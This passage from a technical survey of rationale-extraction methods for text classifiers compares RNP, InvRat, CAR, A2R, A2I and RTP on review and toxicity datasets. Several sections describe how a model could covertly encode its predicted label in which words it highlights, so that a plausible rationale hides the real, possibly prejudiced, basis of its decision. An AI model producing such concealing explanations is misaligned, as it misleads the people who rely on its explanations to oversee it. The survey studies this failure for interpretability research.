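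Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, ran both methods with BERT, a pretrained language model. InvRat led 36.7 to 25.2 on appearance, 33.2 to 32.0 on aroma and 31.9 to 29.7 on palate, but the last two leads are within the variation between runs. All three teams that ran both methods themselves found InvRat ahead on appearance, while its advantage on the other aspects is less certain. Still, the 60.0 suggests that a well-tuned RNP may be a much stronger baseline than the one InvRat beat in 2020.

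### Methods that need no environments

Yue and colleagues propose Inter_RAT, which tries to remove the influence of a hidden common cause, or confounder. Their example is a manslaughter case in which a man punches another during a trivial fight and then tries to resuscitate him. Intentional homicide is the more common charge and often comes with words about violence and death, so a model may select those words and ignore the signs of negligence. Inter_RAT considers how the context of each possible charge would affect the selection and averages the results according to how common each charge is:

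P(R | do(X)) = Σ P(R | X, cᵢ) P(cᵢ)

R is the rationale, cᵢ is one value of the confounder, and "do" marks the effect of setting X directly instead of observing it. The formula is sound if the confounder is known. Inter_RAT uses the set of labels in place of the confounder, which may miss other common causes such as a brewery's reputation. Inter_RAT's F1 for appearance was 54.6 with about 12% of the text selected, well above the score Yue and colleagues reported for InvRat but below the 60.0 Liu and colleagues reported for RNP.

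CR, Zhang and colleagues' method, favors words that are both necessary and sufficient for the label. For each selected word, it estimates the probability that the label holds when the word is selected and changes when it is not. With BERT, CR scored 39.0 on appearance, 49.1 on aroma and 38.1 on palate, ahead of InvRat on all three. To keep word-by-word testing computationally feasible, the researchers prepared a version of the beer data without reviews of more than 120 tokens.

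*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* introduces minimum conditional dependence (MCD) as an alternative to MMI. It looks for a rationale that leaves the unselected words with nothing more to add about the label, and measures what they would add by the divergence between P(Y|X) and P(Y|Z). But by the chain rule of information,

I(Y; X) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; unselected words | Z)

The total on the left is fixed, so minimizing the last term is the same as maximizing I(Y; Z). With this measure, MCD and MMI have the same ideal rationale under the same length limit. Any advantage MCD has must come from training, where its generator learns to match the prediction from the full text instead of the label. MCD scored 63.9 on appearance, 40 points above the copied RNP score but only 4 above the score from Liu and colleagues' own run of RNP.

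Liu and colleagues' newer criterion, maximizing the remaining discrepancy (MRD), differs in substance from MMI because it trains the generator to select the words whose removal changes the prediction most. In the three-feature example, removing the palate comment X₃ changes nothing, because X₁ and X₂ already contain all it reveals about the label. MRD therefore treats X₃ as noise, as intended. But it cannot separate X₁ from X₂, because both have the same statistical relation to Y in the first environment. Liu and colleagues also assume that spurious features share a common cause with the real evidence. This assumption excludes features that the label itself influences, such as the overall verdict. At about 10%, MRD's F1 scores were 65.7 for appearance, 68.1 for aroma and 63.5 for palate, compared with 60.0, 43.5 and 52.4 for RNP.

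### Where the environments come from

To use InvRat, someone has to divide the data into environments where the link between spurious words and the label changes, though they don't need to list those words. Building the beer environments required knowing that the ratings for other aspects were the source of the spurious link. Zhang and colleagues found "no principled guidance" for choosing environments. Each comment in their beer data had a score for only one aspect, so they trained models to fill in the missing scores to build InvRat's environments. They left InvRat out of their hotel comparison because those reviews lacked suitable scores.

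Toxic-language detection is a more natural application, because the likely biases are known in advance. Classifiers often label harmless tweets as toxic if they mention a minority group or use African American English. In *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021) trained InvRat on 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets. One version defined its environments by a word list, and another by the dialect that a separate model assigned to each tweet. The table shows the percentage of non-toxic tweets in each group that the classifiers labeled toxic.

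| Method | Inoffensive identity terms | Offensive identity terms | Other offensive words | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 8.4 | 81.0 | 63.4 | 16.9 |
| Deleting listed words | 18.3 | 78.6 | 61.7 | 18.7 |
| InvRat, word-list environments | 3.4 | 76.2 | 61.1 | 19.6 |
| InvRat, dialect environments | 3.4 | 71.4 | 57.9 | 14.0 |

The dialect version reduced errors in all four groups, but the word-list version increased them for African American English, so the results depend on the choice of environments. Overall F1 fell only from 91.7 to 91.0. For tweets with inoffensive identity terms, it fell from 90.1 to about 86 even though there were fewer false alarms, so InvRat must have missed more of the toxic tweets. Among the saved InvRat models with close to the best F1 on validation data, Chuang and colleagues chose the one with the fewest false alarms. They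 describe this procedure only for InvRat, so part of its advantage may come from the selection.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for shortcuts without preset groups. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns as short code snippets, such as a test for the word "never". Statistical tests then keep only the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. The method checks whether a classifier relies on a pattern by having another language model remove it from the text while preserving the meaning, then measuring how the prediction changes.

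When classifying whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and the related model RoBERTa relied on six. Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed patterns to divide the training data into balanced groups and reduce the classifiers' reliance on them. On online comments, this gave 70.1% accuracy for the worst-performing group, the same as training with hand-labeled groups. The patterns could also define environments for InvRat, although the researchers applied them to classifiers that read the full text. They might not cover a shortcut like the palate comment, which is a whole topic and can take many forms.

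## Whether the selected text is a faithful explanation

CAR and InvRat change what the generator learns to select, but in both methods the generator still reads the whole text first. Unselected words can therefore affect the label by influencing which words the generator selects, despite certification of exclusion, the guarantee that unselected words don't contribute to the prediction.

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, give an extreme example. An ordinary classifier reads the full text and predicts a label. A selector then passes on the first word of the text if the prediction is positive and the first two words if it is negative. A second classifier only has to count the words to recover the prediction. It is as accurate as the first and never receives an unselected word, but the rationale does not explain why the text got its label.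 In a less obvious version, the selector passes on the three most positive or most negative words. Readers would find this rationale reasonable, although the first classifier may have relied on other words. A generator could learn to do the jobs of both the first classifier and the selector, so the model's design would not reveal the problem.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe a fictional review of a film about Iran, whose writer is "disappointed" that it is so short. Suppose "Iran" predicts a negative label better than "disappointed" does. The generator could choose a negative label because of "Iran" but select "disappointed". If it selects "disappointed" only when it has chosen that label, the predictor can reliably infer the label from the word. A reader would then think the model had made an innocent mistake, when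 its decision was based on prejudice.

To look for hidden signals in real models, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decision from the mask, without any words. For RNP, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time on IMDB movie reviews, where guessing would give 50%, and 41.4% of the time on news articles with four possible topics. On a three-way task about clinical trials, it did no better than chance. As they point out, this does not prove that the predictor uses the mask as a signal, because genuine evidence may also appear in different places in positive and negative reviews.

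### An adversary that reads the unselected words

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu and colleagues tried to prevent degeneration by setting three conditions for a rationale. Write Zᶜ for the unselected words. Sufficiency requires the rationale to predict the label as well as the full text does:

p(Y | Z) = p(Y | X)

Comprehensiveness requires the unselected words to leave more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does, by a margin h:

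H(Y | Zᶜ) ≥ H(Y | Z) + h

Compactness limits how many words are selected and how many separate pieces they form. A code made of commas and full stops can be sufficient and compact, but it fails the comprehensiveness condition because the real evidence is still among the unselected words.

A third network, the complement predictor, enforces this condition by trying to predict the label from the unselected words. If L_p is the ordinary predictor's loss and L_c is the complement predictor's, the generator minimizes

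L_p + λ max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

plus the penalties for length and continuity. The second term disappears once the complement predictor's loss is larger by at least h.

Yu and colleagues proved that any selection meeting all three conditions minimizes this objective. They did not prove that such a selection exists, and a short passage may never predict the label as well as the full review. The conditions also allow a selection to contain a code alongside real evidence. Zheng and colleagues note that a generator could select all the relevant words and add its one-word or two-word code, and the predictor could then use only the code.

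The paper also proposes an introspective generator, which first predicts the label from the full text and then uses that prediction to choose the rationale. This should help it find relevant words, but it also means the generator could encode the predicted label in its choice of words. The table shows the results for beer appearance, where a classifier given the full text was 87.6% accurate.

| Method | Accuracy, 10% selected | Precision, 10% selected | Recall, 20% selected |
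|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 82.1 | 86.1 | 80.0 |
| RNP with complement predictor | 83.5 | 86.5 | 85.2 |
| Introspective generator alone | 87.1 | 68.4 | 59.6 |
| Introspective generator with complement predictor | 86.2 | 85.7 | 79.4 |

Introspection alone nearly matched the full-text accuracy, but its rationales were much worse, as one would expect if the generator was encoding its prediction. Adding the complement predictor recovered most of the lost rationale quality, but the version without introspection produced the best rationales.

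The complement predictor removed less evidence from the unselected words than intended. On comments about appearance alone, a classifier given only the words RNP left out was right 74.6% of the time, and with both additions it was still right 73.6% of the time. People who read only the unselected words guessed the label correctly 58.0% of the time with the full method and 63.5% with RNP. They judged the words insufficient in 54.0% of cases with the full method and 43.5% with RNP.

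### How a poor selection becomes locked in

Even without a code, the generator and predictor can settle on the wrong text. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls this interlocking and illustrates it with a text of two sentences, A and B, where A is more informative. Both networks receive the same payoff, the negative of the prediction loss.

| | Predictor fitted to A | Predictor fitted to B |
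|---|---|---|
| Generator selects A | −1 | −10 |
| Generator selects B | −20 | −2 |

The best outcome is for both networks to use A. But if both start with B, neither gains by switching alone. The generator's payoff would fall from −2 to −10, and the predictor's from −2 to −20.

Let π be the probability that the generator selects A. The expected loss is 20 − 19π with a predictor fitted to A and 2 + 8π with one fitted to B. Both are straight lines. If the predictor always adapts to the generator, the loss is the lower of the two:

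L*(π) = min(20 − 19π, 2 + 8π)

This starts at 2 when the generator always selects B, rises to 7.3 when it selects A two-thirds of the time, and falls to 1 when it always selects A. Gradient descent starting near B will therefore move back toward B.

The general proof works the same way. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is the sum of the losses for each possible selection, weighted by their probabilities, so it is linear in those probabilities. Training the predictor takes the minimum over many such linear functions, which is always concave. A concave function can have several local minima at the corners of its domain, where the generator always makes the same selection for a given text. It doesn't have to, because a straight line is also concave. If one predictor could handle A and B as well as the two specialized ones do, the loss would be 2 − π, which has only one minimum. The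 theorem therefore shows how interlocking can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

The proposed remedy, A2R (attention-to-rationale), adds a predictor that reads the whole text and weights each word or sentence. The same weights determine which parts the ordinary predictor receives. The generator learns from the attention-based predictor's loss plus a penalty for disagreement between the two predictors. Only the ordinary predictor is used after training, which preserves certification of exclusion.

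Yu and colleagues proved that the attention-based loss is convex, and so has no inferior local minima, under three assumptions. The loss must be strongly convex in the weights for every fixed predictor, with constant μ. Using a predictor trained for other weights must add no more than l/2 times the squared distance between the two sets of weights to the loss. Finally, μ must be at least l.

Because these assumptions may be impossible to check in practice, the paper also proves convexity for a predictor powerful enough to reach the lowest possible loss, as long as no two word vectors point in the same direction. Such a predictor can recover any word with a nonzero weight, however small. Neither theorem covers A2R's combined objective.

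The researchers tested A2R by creating interlocking in two ways. In one test, they first trained the predictor on only the opening sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance. In the other, they added punctuation to that sentence, and the punctuation matched the label 70% to 80% of the time. The table gives F1 scores against human annotations.

| Training | Aroma, RNP | Aroma, A2R | Palate, RNP | Palate, A2R |
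|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence only for 10 epochs | 61.5 | 69.2 | 5.5 | 45.5 |
| First sentence only for 15 epochs | 49.3 | 51.7 | 1.3 | 27.7 |
| First sentence only for 20 epochs | 11.0 | 46.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Punctuation matches 70% | 63.4 | 69.0 | 47.3 | 50.1 |
| Punctuation matches 75% | 52.3 | 60.5 | 0.6 | 47.9 |
| Punctuation matches 80% | 3.4 | 53.2 | 0.6 | 43.5 |
| Ordinary training | 65.9 | 70.0 | 51.0 | 58.0 |

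A2R usually recovered from the initial training when RNP did not. In the 80% palate test, RNP selected the first sentence of every review and still reached 82.0% accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure. A2R failed on palate after 20 epochs of initial training, as did a version trained with attention alone. The researchers suspect that the long initial training left the predictor with gradients too small to learn from.

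With ordinary training, A2R gained 4.1 points on aroma and 7.0 on palate (the paper's text says 4.5 and 7.4), but only 0.1 on appearance. On movie reviews, its F1 was 34.9, compared with 24.1 for RNP. Early in training for aroma and palate, RNP selected comments on the overall verdict in more than 20% of reviews. This fits the interlocking account, but the correlation between ratings could also produce this pattern.

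### Correlations created by the generator

InvRat deals with spurious features that are already in the data. Liu and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that the generator can also create them. A full stop may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, but if the generator selects it mainly from positive ones, it becomes a sign of a positive label in the predictor's input.

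They trained a generator only to select about 10% of each review, without training it to help the predictor. A predictor trained on these essentially random selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews for beer aroma. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same selections. They take this as evidence that the selected words contained little sentiment.

Overfitting is a more likely explanation for the 95%, because the result did not carry over to validation reviews. A code based on the generator's habits should work on new reviews, since the generator would select from them in the same way. A predictor that had memorized fragments of the training reviews would fail on new ones, as this one did. The 58% may understate how much sentiment the fragments contained, because the full-text predictor had never trained on fragments.

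The remedy, A2I, adds an attacker that selects words from each review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select one from a negative review. Training then pushes the predictor toward giving each label a 50% probability on whatever the attacker selects.

The attacker could also find real evidence in a mixed review, such as "creamy" in a negative one. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the word appears in 60% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones. If the generator selects it from the positive reviews and the attacker from the negative ones, the predictor learns to give it a positive probability of

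(0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 87.5%

Even if the word were equally common in both, the probability would be 75%, so the predictor would still treat it as positive.

Without this training, the attacker fooled RNP's predictor at a high rate, which fell to about 50% with training. Mixed reviews also give the attacker real evidence to use, so the high rate does not prove that the predictor relied on meaningless patterns. As a separate check, the table compares the selected text with human annotations. It shows F1 scores with about 10% of the text selected, and scores for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, which had no length limit.

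| Method | Beer: appearance | Beer: aroma | Beer: palate | Hotel: location | Hotel: service | Hotel: cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 48.8 | 63.7 | 58.7 | 47.1 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
| RNP with A2I | 57.8 | 66.6 | 62.0 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 36.4 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 60.2 | 59.8 | 50.4 | 46.8 | 53.3 | 39.9 |
| Llama, two examples | 15.7 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 51.6 | 48.3 | 41.1 |

A2I improved RNP on all six aspects, and at the longer lengths tested on beer, though by as little as 0.9 points. The size of the gains is uncertain because each text result comes from a single random seed and the RNP scores for hotels come from an earlier paper.

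The comparison with Llama is even weaker. Its rationales could be any length, which makes the F1 scores hard to compare, and the fine-tuning used only the class labels. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024, far behind current ones. More importantly for faithfulness, Llama reads the whole review and then writes a rationale, so nothing guarantees that the quoted words determined its label.

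### Small changes and inserted sentences

If people understood how the generator selects words, they could judge whether its selection concealed a decision. Zheng and colleagues tested this by replacing single words in movie-review sentences with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". Human raters found that 91 of 100 such changes preserved the sentiment.

Among word replacements that left the prediction the same, 22.6% altered the rationale of an RNP model and 33.5% altered that of a newer model. In the newer model, more than 70% of the altered rationales involved words other than the replacement. Graduate students with machine-learning knowledge tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences and got 45 of 80 right, close to chance.

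An unstable rationale can still be faithful, because the model may have used different words each time. But the results make it hard to argue that people can detect a hidden decision by studying examples. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) also found that attacks can change rationales without changing predictions, and that training models to keep their predictions stable does little to stabilize their rationales.

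Selecting a rationale could still protect the prediction if the generator leaves out misleading text. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) inserted sentences such as "The tea looks horrible" into positive beer reviews and added similar text to inputs for other tasks. They compared a full-text BERT classifier with two rationale methods, VIB and SPECTRA. The table shows scores before and after the attack.

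| Task | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| Question answering (MultiRC) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

The attack lowered the rationale methods' scores less than the full-text model's on four of the five tasks, but the rationale methods did not always score higher afterward. On SQuAD, the full-text model was still ahead. The beer reviews were the only task where both rationale methods had a large advantage.

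The hotel results depended on the inserted words. When the researchers added "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time. It responded to a word about cleanliness even though the sentence was about a car. In the beer reviews, it selected "horrible" or "fabulous" from the sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time.

Training VIB on human rationales made it more vulnerable on all three tasks where such annotations were available. On fact checking, its loss under attack rose from 5.2 to 8.8 points. Inserting random Wikipedia sentences during training and teaching the generator to leave them out was a more effective defense, and cut VIB's loss to 0.6 points. These experiments did not include CAR, InvRat or A2R, so they are only indirect evidence about those methods.

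### Predicting first and explaining afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to how people read highlighted text. Readers may take it as a summary that the model made before deciding, or as evidence for a decision it had already made. Training a generator on the label does not ensure that either reading is correct. The generator may decide on a label before selecting words, in which case the rationale is not a neutral summary, and the words it selects may not be the ones that led to its decision.

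They propose reversing the order, so that a classifier first predicts the label from the full text and a selector then finds words that lead the same classifier to the same prediction. This guarantees that the highlighted words support the decision, and the selector can no longer influence that decision. But the classifier uses the full text, so certification of exclusion no longer applies.

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) also has the classifier read the full text. A single transformer, the type of network behind BERT and current language models, predicts the label and scores every word as evidence for each class. During training, the model uses these scores to blend words into a neutral background, making one version of the text that keeps mainly the evidence and another that keeps mainly the rest. It then adjusts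 the scores so that the classifier predicts the correct label from the first version but not from the second. The classifier does not train on either version, so it cannot learn a code from the selections.

They compared this model, RTP, with the earlier methods on movie reviews and on abstracts from invasion biology, where the task is to identify which hypothesis a paper addresses. For the rationale scores, each method selected as many words as people had marked.

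| Method | Movies: rationale F1 | Abstracts: rationale F1 | Abstracts: classification F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 50.8 | 27.0 | 75.3 |
| Three-player | 46.5 | 28.6 | 70.3 |
| CAR | 37.6 | 28.0 | not reported |
| A2R | 48.6 | 26.4 | 65.4 |
| RTP | 54.4 | 41.6 | 77.7 |

RTP produced the best rationales on both datasets and classified about as well as an ordinary full-text model. RNP beat all three MIT-IBM successors on movie reviews, which reverses the 2021 result for A2R.

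To measure faithfulness, Brinner and Zarrieß removed the highest-scoring words and recorded how far the probability of the correct label fell. On movie reviews, the average fall was 0.85 for RTP and between 0.21 and 0.35 for RNP, the three-player method and A2R. RTP has an advantage on this test because it is trained to do almost the same thing. When the classifier received only the highest-scoring words from the abstracts, the probability of the correct label fell by 0.09 for RTP and rose by 0.05 for RNP. RTP's scores can therefore identify words that matter to the classifier, but they cannot rule out that unmarked words also influence it.
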